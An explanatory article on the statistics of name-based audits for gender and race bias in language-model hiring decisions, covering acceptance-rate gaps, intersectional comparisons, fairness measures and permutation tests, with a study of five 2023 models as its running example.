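# Measuring acceptance-rate gaps between gender and race groups in decisions made by language models

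## How a name-based audit produces acceptance rates

A name-based audit is an experiment for detecting discrimination. The auditor submits the same application many times, changing only the applicant's name, and compares how often it succeeds under names that people associate with different genders and races. Social scientists have used this method to study employers, landlords and other human decision-makers for about half a century. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because employers could use them to read and rate job applications.

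A name-based audit produces an acceptance rate for each group, which is the share of the group's applications that the decision-maker accepts. If the applications differ only in the names, a difference between two groups' rates is due to either the names or chance, and much of the statistics used in auditing is for telling these apart.

### The experiment with employers

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) reports the field experiment that most later audits build on. Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 made-up résumés. They typically sent each employer four, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly chose one résumé to carry a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington, and gave the other a distinctively White name, such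 as Emily Walsh. Because the names were assigned at random, the two groups of résumés had the same schooling and experience on average, so only the names could explain a systematic difference in employers' responses.

Bertrand and Mullainathan used the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 to find names far more frequent in one racial group than in the other. For each name, they then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of a person with that name, and dropped the names that people did not reliably associate with the expected group. Maurice and Jerome, for instance, are distinctively African-American in the birth records, but many people do not perceive them that way.

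Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 applicants with White names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with African-American names. The difference between the two rates is 3.20 percentage points, and the first rate is 50% higher than the second. Both statements are correct, but the second sounds more dramatic, so it helps to check which one an audit reports.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, and found a gap of 2.1 points between distinctively White and distinctively Black names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 140 such experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and changed little over time.

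### Chance error, the null hypothesis and the p-value

Two groups can have different acceptance rates in an audit even if the decision-maker treats them alike. In an invented example, a language model accepts 300 of 1,000 applications under men's names and 270 of 1,000 under women's, so the acceptance rates are 30% and 27%, a gap of 3 percentage points. But language models usually pick their words partly at random, so rerunning the same audit would give somewhat different counts, perhaps 288 and 281.

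The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For a rate p estimated from n independent decisions it is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which comes to 1.4 percentage points for each of the two groups. To get the standard error of the gap, one squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the root: 2.0 points. The observed gap of 3 points is therefore about one and a half standard errors away from zero.

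The null hypothesis is that the name makes no difference, so the true gap is zero. The p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation hold. In the invented audit it is about 0.14, so if names had no effect, roughly one audit in seven would show a gap of 3 points or more. If the auditor had collected 10,000 decisions per group and found the same 30% and 27%, the standard error of the gap would be 0.64 points and the p-value about three in a million. The p-value would be smaller because the same gap would be backed by more evidence. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is at or below 0.05, or sometimes 0.01.

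These definitions are easy to misuse. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misreadings, several of which turn up in audits. A p-value is calculated by assuming that the model treats men and women equally, so a p-value of 0.14 does not mean there is a 14% chance that it does. Nor does it show that the model treats them equally. The invented audit found a gap of 3 points, so a true gap of 6 points would fit the data just as well as a true gap of zero. With enough data, even a gap too small to matter will be statistically significant.

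In the employer experiment, the same arithmetic gives the gap of 3.20 percentage points a standard error of 0.78 points. The gap is about four standard errors from zero, and its p-value rounds to 0.0000 in the published table. This calculation treats the callbacks as independent, but they are not fully independent because each employer saw several résumés and the same first names recurred. Bertrand and Mullainathan also allowed for correlation between callbacks that shared an employer or a first name, and the gap stayed significant. Such correlation is a more serious problem in audits of language models, where an auditor may put one name into thousands of prompts.

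### From employers to language models

An auditor can't send a company the same résumé under 300 names, so audits of employers have to spread the names over different résumés and rely on randomization. With a language model that receives each prompt separately, without access to the previous ones, the auditor can submit exactly the same text under every name and repeat the test as often as the budget allows.

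Audits of language models still rely on names as a signal. Bertrand and Mullainathan listed this as a weakness of their design, because some employers may not notice a name or connect it with a race, and people with highly distinctive names do not represent everyone in their group. With a model, the auditor can check the connection directly. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and similar cues. Before comparing the scores, they asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched what the researchers had intended more than 90% of the time, though some of the weaker models refused or gave unusable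 replies.

Gaebler and colleagues also point out that a screening system that deletes names and pronouns before scoring applications would pass a name-based audit perfectly, but could still penalize a group through other clues in the text. In their data, language models could infer race and gender fairly well from applications without names. An acceptance-rate gap in a name-based audit measures the effect of the name, which is usually a conservative estimate of the total disadvantage.

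### The running example: 300 names and 41 roles

An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, applied the method in nearly its simplest form. They gave a model a first name and asked it to write an email telling that person the outcome of a job application. The prompt didn't specify whether the applicant had succeeded, so the model had to decide.

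An and colleagues left out the résumé because every detail in it might interact with the name, and they could not have varied all of them in a controlled way. This made the experiment less realistic. They doubt that employers would use a model like this, and offer the experiment as an early warning about bias that may appear in more realistic uses.

An and colleagues used 300 first names, 50 for each of six groups: White, Black and Hispanic women, and White, Black and Hispanic men. The racial associations come from the dataset in *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023), which counts how voters with each name describe their own race in the registration files of six Southern US states. An and colleagues kept the names that occur more than 1,000 times, about 8,000 of the dataset's 136,000 first names. They assigned each name to the race of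 more than half of its bearers, and took the majority gender from the baby-name records of the US Social Security Administration. For each group, they then chose the 50 names with the highest share of bearers from the majority race. Brody and Scott are on the list for White men, Latoya and Imani for Black women, and Luis and Jorge for Hispanic men. Fewer than 15 Asian names met the criteria, so the study has no Asian group.

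This procedure selects the most racially distinctive names rather than the most typical ones, and it draws them from the voter files of only six states. Hispanic Americans make up only 7.9% of registered voters in those states, well below their share of the national population, and about four in five of these Hispanic voters live in Florida, according to Rosenman and colleagues' figures. A list of distinctively Hispanic names from Texas or California might be different.

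A model may also take a Hispanic name as a sign that someone is foreign-born. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, asked two models to judge names alone. One rated the bearers of Hispanic names as foreign-born 70% of the time and the other every time, against at most 10% for Black and White names. A low acceptance rate for Hispanic names may therefore reflect assumptions about immigration as well as ethnicity. An and colleagues tested different models, but the same doubt applies to their Hispanic groups.

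The prompts also varied in role, the applicant's qualifications, and wording. The role, meaning the job named in the prompt, had 41 options: 38 occupations from WinoBias, a dataset for studying gender stereotypes about jobs, plus "software engineer", "CTO" (chief technology officer), and no named job. The prompt described the applicant as highly qualified, somewhat qualified, or not qualified, or left the qualifications unstated. Because a model's answers can shift with the phrasing, An and colleagues used five wordings of the request, one they wrote themselves and four paraphrases of it by ChatGPT. They left the pronouns "he" and "she" out of all five so that only the name would signal gender.

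### Five models and two million emails

Five models wrote the emails: Mistral-7b, three sizes of Meta's Llama2 (7b, 13b and 70b, in billions of parameters), and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. All ran at a temperature of 0.6, which leaves some randomness in the choice of words. To average out part of this, the researchers ran Mistral-7b and the two smaller Llama2 models three times with different random seeds. Llama2-70b and GPT-3.5 were too expensive for the full design, so the researchers tested them on only seven roles (no job named, software engineer, CTO, secretary, hairdresser, carpenter and mechanician). They ran Llama2-70b with one seed and GPT-3.5 with only two of the five wordings.

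The reported number of emails does not quite match this description. Four qualification levels, five wordings and 41 roles make 820 templates, the figure given in the text. With 300 names and three seeds, that would produce 738,000 emails per model. But An and colleagues report 756,000, which would take 840 templates, or 42 roles. The smaller runs are also off by one role: their totals of 144,000, 48,000 and 19,200 emails correspond to eight roles instead of seven. A breakdown of the emails by the education each job requires adds up to 738,000, or 41 jobs. Most likely, the researchers ran 41 named jobs plus the setting without a job, and the written description leaves out one named job. This does not change the rates, but the study's "seven roles" and "41 roles" are probably eight and 42.

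The models wrote more than 2.3 million emails, too many to read. An and colleagues labeled 1,200 by hand as acceptances or rejections and used 840 of these to train a classifier, a support vector machine that uses the weighted frequencies of the words in an email. They first removed the applicants' names so that the classifier could not learn to associate a name with an outcome. Of the 180 emails held back for testing, it labeled 97% correctly.

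Those emails came from early versions of the prompts, so the researchers also checked the classifier on a fresh sample from each of the five models. It made no errors on Mistral-7b and GPT-3.5 and hardly any on Llama2-70b. It did worst on Llama2-7b, where it recognized 97% of the acceptances but only 91% of the rejections, so it counted 9% of the rejections as acceptances. If these errors are equally common in every group, they shrink the measured gap. A true difference of 3 percentage points would appear as 3 × (0.97 − 0.09), or about 2.6.

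The researchers also used the fresh sample to check how many emails were valid, since some were garbled or never stated a decision. They read 180 emails per model, 30 for each group, and counted an email as valid if it was fluent, looked like an email and clearly accepted or rejected the applicant. The share of valid emails was 83% for Mistral-7b, 86% for Llama2-7b, 94% and 95% for the two larger Llama2 models, and 100% for GPT-3.5. Within each model, they found no statistically significant difference between any two groups and concluded that validity rates were very similar across groups.

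That conclusion is too strong for 30 emails per group. Among Mistral-7b's emails, 77% were valid for White women and 93% for White men. This 16-point difference is large, but with samples this small its p-value is still around 0.07, and Greenland and colleagues stress that a non-significant result does not establish that two rates are equal. A difference in validity could bias the acceptance rates because the invalid emails seem to have stayed in the data. The totals match a design in which every email counts, so the classifier must have labeled the garbled ones too. If it tended to label them as rejections, a group with more garbled emails would have a lower acceptance rate for reasons unrelated to hiring. This bias remains possible for Mistral-7b but is of little concern for GPT-3.5, whose sampled emails were all valid.

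### The acceptance rates

The table gives the percentage of emails that the classifier labeled as acceptances. The number in brackets after each model is the number of roles, by the study's count.

| Group | Mistral-7b (7) | Mistral-7b (41) | Llama2-7b (7) | Llama2-7b (41) | Llama2-13b (7) | Llama2-13b (41) | Llama2-70b (7) | GPT-3.5 (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 52.61 | 54.88 | 49.72 | 49.65 | 35.13 | 34.02 | 26.59 | 27.23 |
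| White men | 54.89 | 57.16 | 49.70 | 49.51 | 34.69 | 33.14 | 26.66 | 25.11 |
| Black women | 55.36 | 57.16 | 51.00 | 50.70 | 33.15 | 33.05 | 28.06 | 26.25 |
| Black men | 53.89 | 55.90 | 49.99 | 49.45 | 33.42 | 32.46 | 27.23 | 25.29 |
| Hispanic women | 55.03 | 56.99 | 49.28 | 49.02 | 32.65 | 32.26 | 26.46 | 28.23 |
| Hispanic men | 52.80 | 54.90 | 48.56 | 47.36 | 31.57 | 30.38 | 26.95 | 24.45 |
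| Max Difference | 2.75 | 2.28 | 2.44 | 3.34 | 3.56 | 3.64 | 1.60 | 3.78 |
| Average | 54.10 | 56.16 | 49.71 | 49.28 | 33.43 | 32.55 | 26.99 | 26.09 |
| Number of emails | 144,000 | 756,000 | 144,000 | 756,000 | 144,000 | 756,000 | 48,000 | 19,200 |

"Max Difference" is the highest of the six rates in a column minus the lowest. For GPT-3.5, the highest is 28.23% for Hispanic women and the lowest is 24.45% for Hispanic men, a difference of 3.78 percentage points. "Average" is the mean of the six rates, which equals the acceptance rate over all the emails because the groups are the same size. An and colleagues compare each group's rate with this overall rate and use a permutation test to judge whether the difference is larger than expected by chance.

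Overall acceptance rates vary far more between models than between groups. Mistral-7b accepts more than half of all applicants and GPT-3.5 about a quarter. We can learn little about hiring from either rate, because each is an average over prompts as different as "highly qualified" and "not qualified". An auditor compares groups within a column, where the prompts were the same for every group.

These differences range from 1.60 to 3.78 points, and their precision varies widely between columns. If every email were an independent decision, the standard error of a single group's rate would be about 0.14 points in the 41-role columns, where each group has 126,000 emails. It would be 0.3 points for the same three models on seven roles, 0.5 for Llama2-70b and 0.8 for GPT-3.5, which has the largest gap in the table but the least data, with only 3,200 emails per group. The uncertainty may well be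 larger in every column, because all the emails for a group share the same 50 names.

The table only partly supports the ranking of groups that An and colleagues describe, and it supports the low position of Hispanic men better than the high position of White men. They write that acceptance rates are "uniformly lowest" for Hispanic men's names, but this holds in five of the eight columns. White women have the lowest rate in both Mistral-7b columns, by a very small margin, and Hispanic women have the lowest rate for Llama2-70b. The abstract also names White men as the group with the highest acceptance rate in aggregate, but in the table they rank first only in the 41-role column for Mistral-7b, where they tie with Black women. Averaged over the three 41-role columns, the rate is 47.0% for Black women, 46.6% for White men and 44.2% for Hispanic men.

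All five models date from 2023, so their results are out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on pairs of applications that were identical except for a Black or White name. GPT-3.5 favored the White names. None of the other thirteen models, all from 2024 or later, did so significantly, and most slightly favored the Black names.

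## Why gender and race are combined into groups

An auditor who varies both gender and race can compare acceptance rates in two ways. A marginal comparison uses one attribute and averages over the other, for example all women against all men. An intersectional comparison uses combinations of the two, such as Black women or Hispanic men. Each combination is called an intersectional group, or cell, because it fills one cell of a table with gender in the rows and race in the columns. An and colleagues use two genders and three races, which gives six cells.

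Marginal comparisons, which look at gender or race alone, are simpler and have more data behind them, but they can completely miss discrimination against groups defined by both. Lawyers encountered this problem decades before anyone audited a language model.

### A lawsuit and a thought experiment

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), Emma DeGraffenreid and other Black women sued General Motors for laying off its most recently hired workers first, arguing that this rule prolonged earlier discrimination against Black women. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri allowed them to claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It rejected the sex claim, partly because General Motors had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It dismissed the race claim but left the women free to join another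 lawsuit against the company.

The court's argument about sex relies on a marginal comparison. A company can hire many women without hiring a single Black woman, so its record of hiring women does not show that it treated Black women fairly. The court also feared the creation of new protected classes, governed only by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The appeals court affirmed the decision in part in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*. In 1980 another federal appeals court took the opposite view in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association*, holding that discrimination against Black women can exist even if an employer treats Black men and White women fairly.

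The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), criticized antidiscrimination law for treating race and gender as mutually exclusive categories, which she called a "single-axis framework". Her term for the alternative, intersectionality, is now standard in fairness research.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows how measuring gender and race separately can hide gaps between combined groups. In its example, a population is divided equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and a system accepts every Black man and every White woman but nobody else. The acceptance rate is 50% for men, women, Black people and White people, so there is no gap by gender or by race alone. But the rate is 100% for two of the combined groups and 0% for the other two. The paper calls this "fairness gerrymandering".

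Real systems produce milder versions of this problem unintentionally. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods for making classifiers fairer often equalize the groups on each attribute but leave substantial gaps between combinations of attributes. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues write that recent bias audits mostly ignore these combinations (*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, 2026).

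### Mistral-7b: small marginal gaps, larger gaps between cells

An and colleagues' results for Mistral-7b across 41 roles resemble the thought experiment, but on a much smaller scale. The table shows the six acceptance rates by race and gender, with their averages. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the differences come from unrounded averages.

| | Women | Men | Average | Women minus men |
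|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54.88 | 57.16 | 56.02 | −2.28 |
| Black | 57.16 | 55.90 | 56.53 | +1.26 |
| Hispanic | 56.99 | 54.90 | 55.94 | +2.09 |
| All | 56.34 | 55.99 | 56.16 | +0.36 |

Mistral-7b's acceptance rates differ by up to 2.28 points across the six combinations of gender and race. The gaps are much smaller when gender and race are measured separately. Women are ahead of men by 0.36 points, and the three races differ by at most 0.59. An auditor who reported only these separate gaps would conclude that the model treats everyone almost alike. White women are accepted less often than White men, while Black and Hispanic women are accepted more often than the men of their race, so the gender gaps mostly cancel when averaged over race.

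Almost all of the gap between White women and White men comes from one of the four qualification levels. When the prompt calls the applicant "somewhat qualified", Mistral-7b accepts 42.90% of White women and 52.83% of White men, while its acceptance rate for Hispanic women is 6 points higher than for Hispanic men. When the prompt doesn't mention qualifications, it accepts White women slightly more often than White men. At the other two levels it accepts nearly everyone or nearly no one, which leaves little room for a gap. No other model in the study has an acceptance rate for White women more than a tenth of a point below its rate for White men.

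White women and Hispanic men have the lowest acceptance rates here, while Black women, the group whose harm concerned Crenshaw, tie for the highest. An auditor who checked only Black women, the group known from the court cases, would have missed both low rates.

### When a low rate is an interaction

White women and Hispanic men have almost the same acceptance rate in this table, 54.88% and 54.90%, but the two attributes explain the rates to different degrees. If gender and race had separate effects that simply added up, one could predict each cell from the averages:

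predicted rate = average for the race + average for the gender − overall average.

The predicted rate for White women is 56.20%, slightly above the overall average, because neither White applicants nor women do badly in general. Their actual rate is 1.32 points lower. The predicted rate for Hispanic men is 55.77%, because Hispanic applicants and men both have below-average rates, and their actual rate is 0.87 points lower. Race and gender taken separately therefore predict about a third of Hispanic men's shortfall from the overall average and none of White women's.

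The interaction contrast measures this directly. It is the gender gap in one race minus the gender gap in another:

(White women − White men) − (Hispanic women − Hispanic men) = −2.28 − 2.09 = −4.37 points.

If the effects of gender and race simply added together, the contrast would be zero. It is −3.54 points between White and Black applicants, but only −0.83 points between Black and Hispanic applicants.

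In Llama2-13b's decisions, also over 41 roles, Hispanic men have a low acceptance rate even though gender and race hardly interact. Their rate is 30.38%, the lowest of the six groups and 2.17 points below average. Women have higher rates than men in all three races, and Hispanic applicants have the lowest rate for both genders. Adding these two effects predicts 30.76% for Hispanic men, only 0.38 points above their actual rate, so an auditor who compared genders and races separately would have found most of the gap.

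An and colleagues test each cell against the overall rate and find a significant shortfall (p < 0.01) for Mistral-7b's White women and for Llama2-13b's Hispanic men. This test can show that a cell's rate is low, but not that the combination of gender and race matters beyond their separate effects. Showing that requires a test of the interaction contrast, which is harder to estimate because it combines the chance errors of four cells. If all emails were independent, the contrast's standard error for Mistral-7b would be 0.28 points, against 0.11 for the marginal gender gap, and matching the gap's precision would take six times as many emails. The extra noise hardly matters here because the contrast is more than 15 of these standard errors, though the true uncertainty is greater because emails share names.

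Whether gender and race interact can also depend on whether rates are compared in percentage points or as ratios. Suppose a model accepts 40% of White men, 20% of White women and 20% of Black men. The predicted rate for Black women is 0% if each attribute subtracts 20 percentage points, and 10% if each halves the rate. An actual rate of 10% would be an interaction in percentage points but not in ratios. For Mistral-7b, the two scales give nearly identical predictions because all six rates are close together.

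A group's low acceptance rate is worth reporting whether or not the separate effects of gender and race predict it, because the group is at a disadvantage either way. The interaction between gender and race helps explain the cause and helps in deciding whether correcting for gender or race alone would help.

### Choosing a reference

The size of a group's acceptance-rate gap depends on which of three common baselines an auditor uses. Mistral-7b's acceptance rate for White women is 1.28 points below the overall average, 1.54 below the rate for everyone else, and 2.28 below the rate for the most accepted group.

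The first two differ because the overall average includes the group itself. Let r be the group's rate and o the rate of everyone else. With six cells of equal size, the group contributes one sixth of the overall average, so

r − overall = r − (r/6 + 5o/6) = (5/6)(r − o).

With six equal groups, a group's gap to the average is five sixths of its gap to everyone else. With two equal groups it would be half, so "women are 0.18 points above average" and "women are 0.36 points above men" describe the same result. The choice of reference does not affect significance, because the standard error shrinks by the same factor as the gap. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares each group with everyone else and notes that using the whole population instead typically makes a minimal difference, especially for small groups. With six equal groups the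 difference is not negligible, so readers comparing two audits need to know which reference each one used.

The overall average also depends on which groups the auditor includes. If An and colleagues had added a seventh group of the same size and Mistral-7b had accepted 60% of it, the average would have risen to 56.71% and the White women's shortfall from 1.28 to 1.83 points, even though the model treated them the same. The most accepted group is a more stable reference in this respect, because it changes only if a new group has a higher acceptance rate. But comparing against it always gives the largest gap, and the auditor picks it after seeing the data, so its high rate may be partly due to chance.

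Kearns and colleagues build their measure, subgroup fairness, on the overall average. For each group they compute

(group's share of the population) × |overall acceptance rate − group's acceptance rate|,

and a system passes if the result stays below a chosen limit for every group. The share is there for statistical reasons: small groups have noisy rates, and the weighting makes it possible to prove that results from a sample carry over to the population. It also means that a large group with a moderate gap can outrank a small group with a bigger one. For Llama2-13b, Hispanic applicants as a whole score 0.41 points and Hispanic men only 0.36, although the men are further from the average.

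Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that this weighting neglects the minorities that intersectional analysis is supposed to protect. In their example, a system accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority makes up 30% of the population, the measure is 14.7 points. If it makes up 1%, the measure falls to 0.7, although the system treats the minority just as badly. The objection is much weaker for an audit with equal cells, because every cell has the same weight.

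An alternative measure, differential fairness, compares every pair of combined gender and race groups, regardless of their size. It takes the ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates and the ratio of their rejection rates, and reports ε (epsilon), the natural logarithm of the largest ratio across all pairs. If all groups have equal rates, ε is zero. For Mistral-7b, the largest ratio is between the rejection rates of White women (45.12%) and White men (42.84%), which gives an ε of 0.052. Grouping by gender alone gives an ε of 0.008, and grouping by race alone gives 0.013.

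Foulds and colleagues prove that ε for a single attribute cannot exceed ε for the combinations. This is because the rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for White, Black and Hispanic women, so it must lie between the highest and the lowest. An auditor who finds only small gaps between the combined groups therefore knows that the gaps by gender and by race are small too. Kearns and colleagues' thought experiment shows that the combined groups can still differ widely when the gaps by gender and by race are small.

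### The cost of smaller groups

Each additional attribute divides the same data among more groups, which makes the estimated gaps between them less precise. With 6,000 decisions and an acceptance rate of 50%, the standard error of the gap between women and men is 1.3 percentage points. It rises to 2.2 points for the gap between two of six gender-race groups, and to 4.5 points if the auditor also distinguishes four age groups, for a total of 24 combined groups.

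The General Motors court worried about permutations, and the number of groups does grow quickly as attributes are combined. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 groups. Kearns and colleagues prove that once there are too many groups to list, even checking whether a system treats them all fairly is computationally hard in the worst case. An auditor also cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect system is "unfair" to the set of people it got wrong, so the groups have to be defined by attributes chosen in advance.

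Ferrara and colleagues work out which disparities can be detected in small groups. They replace a fixed limit, such as "a gap above 10 points is unfair", with a test that adapts to the group's size. The auditor counts the accepted and rejected people inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses the usual standard error and reports a disparity if the p-value is below 0.05.

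If any count is below 30, this method can go badly wrong. The standard error depends on p(1 − p), which is zero when everyone in a group gets the same decision, so even a tiny group's rate can appear exact. In a census dataset, one group consisted of two girls under 18. The usual formula put the gap between them and everyone else at −20.4 to −19.2 percentage points, which is far too narrow a range for two people. For such groups, Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian method. It starts by treating all combinations of rates as equally plausible, updates those plausibilities with the four counts, and simulates many gaps from the result. If the middle 95% of the simulated gaps excludes zero, the test reports a disparity. For the two girls, that range was −19.0 to +48.8 points, which includes zero, so the test was inconclusive.

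The threshold of 30 is a common rule of thumb, and its exact value matters little. On the census data, the number of disparities found across all groups and repetitions was 1,097 with a threshold of either 20 or 30. With a threshold of 1, which applies the usual formula almost everywhere, it rose to 1,159.

Their calculations also show when a group is too small for an audit to detect a disadvantage. If a system rejects 30% of people overall, the test finds a disadvantage in a group of ten only if at least six are rejected. At an overall rejection rate of 40%, at least eight must be rejected, and at 50%, nine. At 90%, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, so the test cannot find a disadvantage in any smaller group. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls this a "no-power zone". Rejection rates in hiring are often near the high end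 of this range. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, more than 90% of applications got no callback.

Combining cells can recover some of the lost precision. For the role of secretary, An and colleagues have only 400 GPT-3.5 emails per cell. Women's acceptance rate is higher than men's by 4.25 points among White applicants, 3.75 among Black applicants and 2.75 among Hispanic applicants. None of these gaps is significant individually, even treating all the emails as independent. Because all three are in the same direction, an auditor can reasonably pool them, and the pooled gap of 3.58 points has a p-value just under 0.05. Averaging makes this gap easier to detect but hid Mistral-7b's gaps, so it makes sense to report both separate and pooled comparisons.

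*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a follow-up to Ferrara and colleagues' work, proposes a score that combines the size of a gap with its uncertainty. This score, the "significant excess", is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, the range of true gaps compatible with the data. If the interval includes zero, the score is zero. For example, GPT-3.5 accepts White men as secretaries 5.65 percentage points less often than everyone else, and Mistral-7b accepts White women 1.54 points less often over all roles. The first gap is larger but less certain, because the rate for White men comes from 400 emails and the rate for White women from 126,000. If the emails are independent, both gaps have a significant excess of about 1.2 points.

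### Fixed populations and designed audits

Most of these methods were developed for data about real people, where the analyst cannot control the size or makeup of each group. For example, a dataset of criminal defendants that Ferrara and colleagues used contains no Asian women under 25. In a name-based audit, the auditor chooses the size of each group. An and colleagues made all six groups the same size and gave them the same mix of jobs.

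Equal cells also make the marginal gaps easier to interpret. Foulds and colleagues give an example of university admissions, with numbers adapted from a medical study, in which 350 people of each gender apply. Gender A has the higher admission rate in both races, 93% against 87% in race 1 and 73% against 69% in race 2, but overall the university admits 78% of gender A and 83% of gender B. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because three quarters of gender A's applicants belong to race 2, which has lower rates, while most of gender B's belong to race 1. It can't happen with equal cells, because the marginal gap is then the plain average of the gaps within each race. In this example, gender A would be about 5 points ahead.

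The averages from this design do not describe any real pool of applicants. One sixth of An and colleagues' names belong to Hispanic men, regardless of their share of the applicants for a given job. To find out how many applicants a biased model would affect, an employer would have to weight each group by its actual share of the applicants.

An auditor can collect more decisions for a group but can't create suitable names, which is why An and colleagues have no Asian group. The study also has no groups for American Indian or Alaska Native applicants or for Native Hawaiian applicants, though both categories are among the five that the EEOC, the agency that enforces employment discrimination law, lists for US federal data on race. Its results don't show how the models would treat applicants from any of these missing groups, and its maximum difference covers only the six groups tested. Adding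 a group could increase that difference but not reduce it.

Nonbinary applicants are also missing, because the baby-name records that An and colleagues used divide names into male and female, and a first name alone would rarely identify someone as nonbinary. To include them, an audit would need another signal, such as pronouns or a statement in the application. Their omission may hide large gaps. Foulds and colleagues cite a survey of 6,450 transgender and gender non-conforming people in which people of color, especially Black respondents, experienced the most serious discrimination.

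## How a permutation test works

A permutation test checks whether a gap between two acceptance rates is larger than chance would likely produce. The auditor keeps the model's decisions as they are, repeatedly shuffles the group labels attached to them, and counts how often the shuffled data show a gap at least as large as the real one. Unlike a z-test, which compares the gap with its standard error, a permutation test doesn't need a formula for the standard error.

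### The procedure

To compare groups A and B, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Calculate the observed gap, which is A's acceptance rate minus B's.
2. Pool the decisions from both groups and deal the labels out again at random, keeping the two groups at their original sizes.
3. Calculate the gap under the new labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every possible relabelling or, if there are too many, for a random sample of several thousand.
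5. Take as the p-value the share of relabellings whose gap is at least as large as the observed one.

A one-sided test counts only gaps in the direction the auditor is looking for. A two-sided test counts large gaps in either direction and is the usual choice if the auditor did not predict which group would do worse.

### A complete example with eight decisions

Suppose an auditor sends a model the same prompt eight times, four times with a man's name and four times with a woman's. The model accepts three of the men and one of the women, so the acceptance rates are 75% and 25%, a gap of 50 percentage points.

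There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight decisions carry the label "man". For example, 16 of these relabellings give the men three acceptances, because there are 4 ways to pick three of the four acceptances and 4 ways to pick one of the four rejections. The table lists all 70 relabellings.

| Men accepted | Women accepted | Gap (points) | Relabellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | +100 | 1 |
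| 3 | 1 | +50 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 36 |
| 1 | 3 | −50 | 16 |
| 0 | 4 | −100 | 1 |

In 17 of the 70 relabellings, the men are ahead by 50 points or more, so the one-sided p-value is 17/70, or 24%. Counting gaps in either direction gives 34/70, or 49%. With only eight decisions, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 50 points about half the time.

The arithmetic comes from an experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935. A colleague said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first, so Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and presented them in random order. Someone who cannot taste the difference picks out the right four with probability 1/70, and gets at least three right with probability 17/70. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, point out that only a few false positive rates are possible in such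 a small experiment. A one-sided test can have a rate of 1.4% or 24.3%, but nothing in between. If a model accepts four of eight applications, four from each group, an auditor who wants to stay below 5% can therefore report a gap only when all four acceptances go to the group suspected of being favored. If the model accepts only three, no result is significant at the 5% level, because even a split of three to zero has a one-sided p-value of 1/14, or 7%.

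### Why the false positive rate is guaranteed

The permutation test is exact, meaning that if the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a p-value at or below 5% is no more than 5%, whatever the sample size. The z-test relies on the normal distribution, so it meets this limit only approximately, and only in large samples.

The sharp null hypothesis is that changing the label would not change the distribution of any decision. If the decisions are also independent, they are exchangeable, which means that swapping their labels does not change their joint distribution. The test's guarantee follows from this exchangeability.

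Without their labels, the eight decisions are four acceptances and four rejections. If the decisions are exchangeable, each of the 70 ways of labelling them was equally likely, so the observed gap is a random draw from the 70 gaps in the table. The p-value is at or below 5% only if the observed gap ranks among the largest 5% of them, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same limit holds for any other number of acceptances, so it holds overall.

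This argument holds however the auditor measures the gap. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2025), in *Randomization Inference*, give the general proof, which goes back to Wassily Hoeffding in 1952. They also show how to make the false positive rate exactly 5% rather than lower, by rejecting the null hypothesis with a suitably chosen probability when the observed gap equals the cutoff. Few auditors would want to tell a company that a random draw decided whether its model discriminates, so in practice they accept a test that is slightly too cautious.

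The labels can be exchangeable for two reasons. The first is random assignment. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to résumés at random, which justifies the shuffling without any assumption about the employers. Hemerik and Goeman reserve the term "randomization test" for such cases. The second is an assumption about the model. Most audits of language models put every name into every prompt, so nothing is assigned at random, and the auditor has to assume that the model's decisions are independent draws from the same distribution under the null hypothesis. Decisions that share a name or come from different prompts may violate this assumption, in which case the auditor has to restrict or regroup the shuffles.

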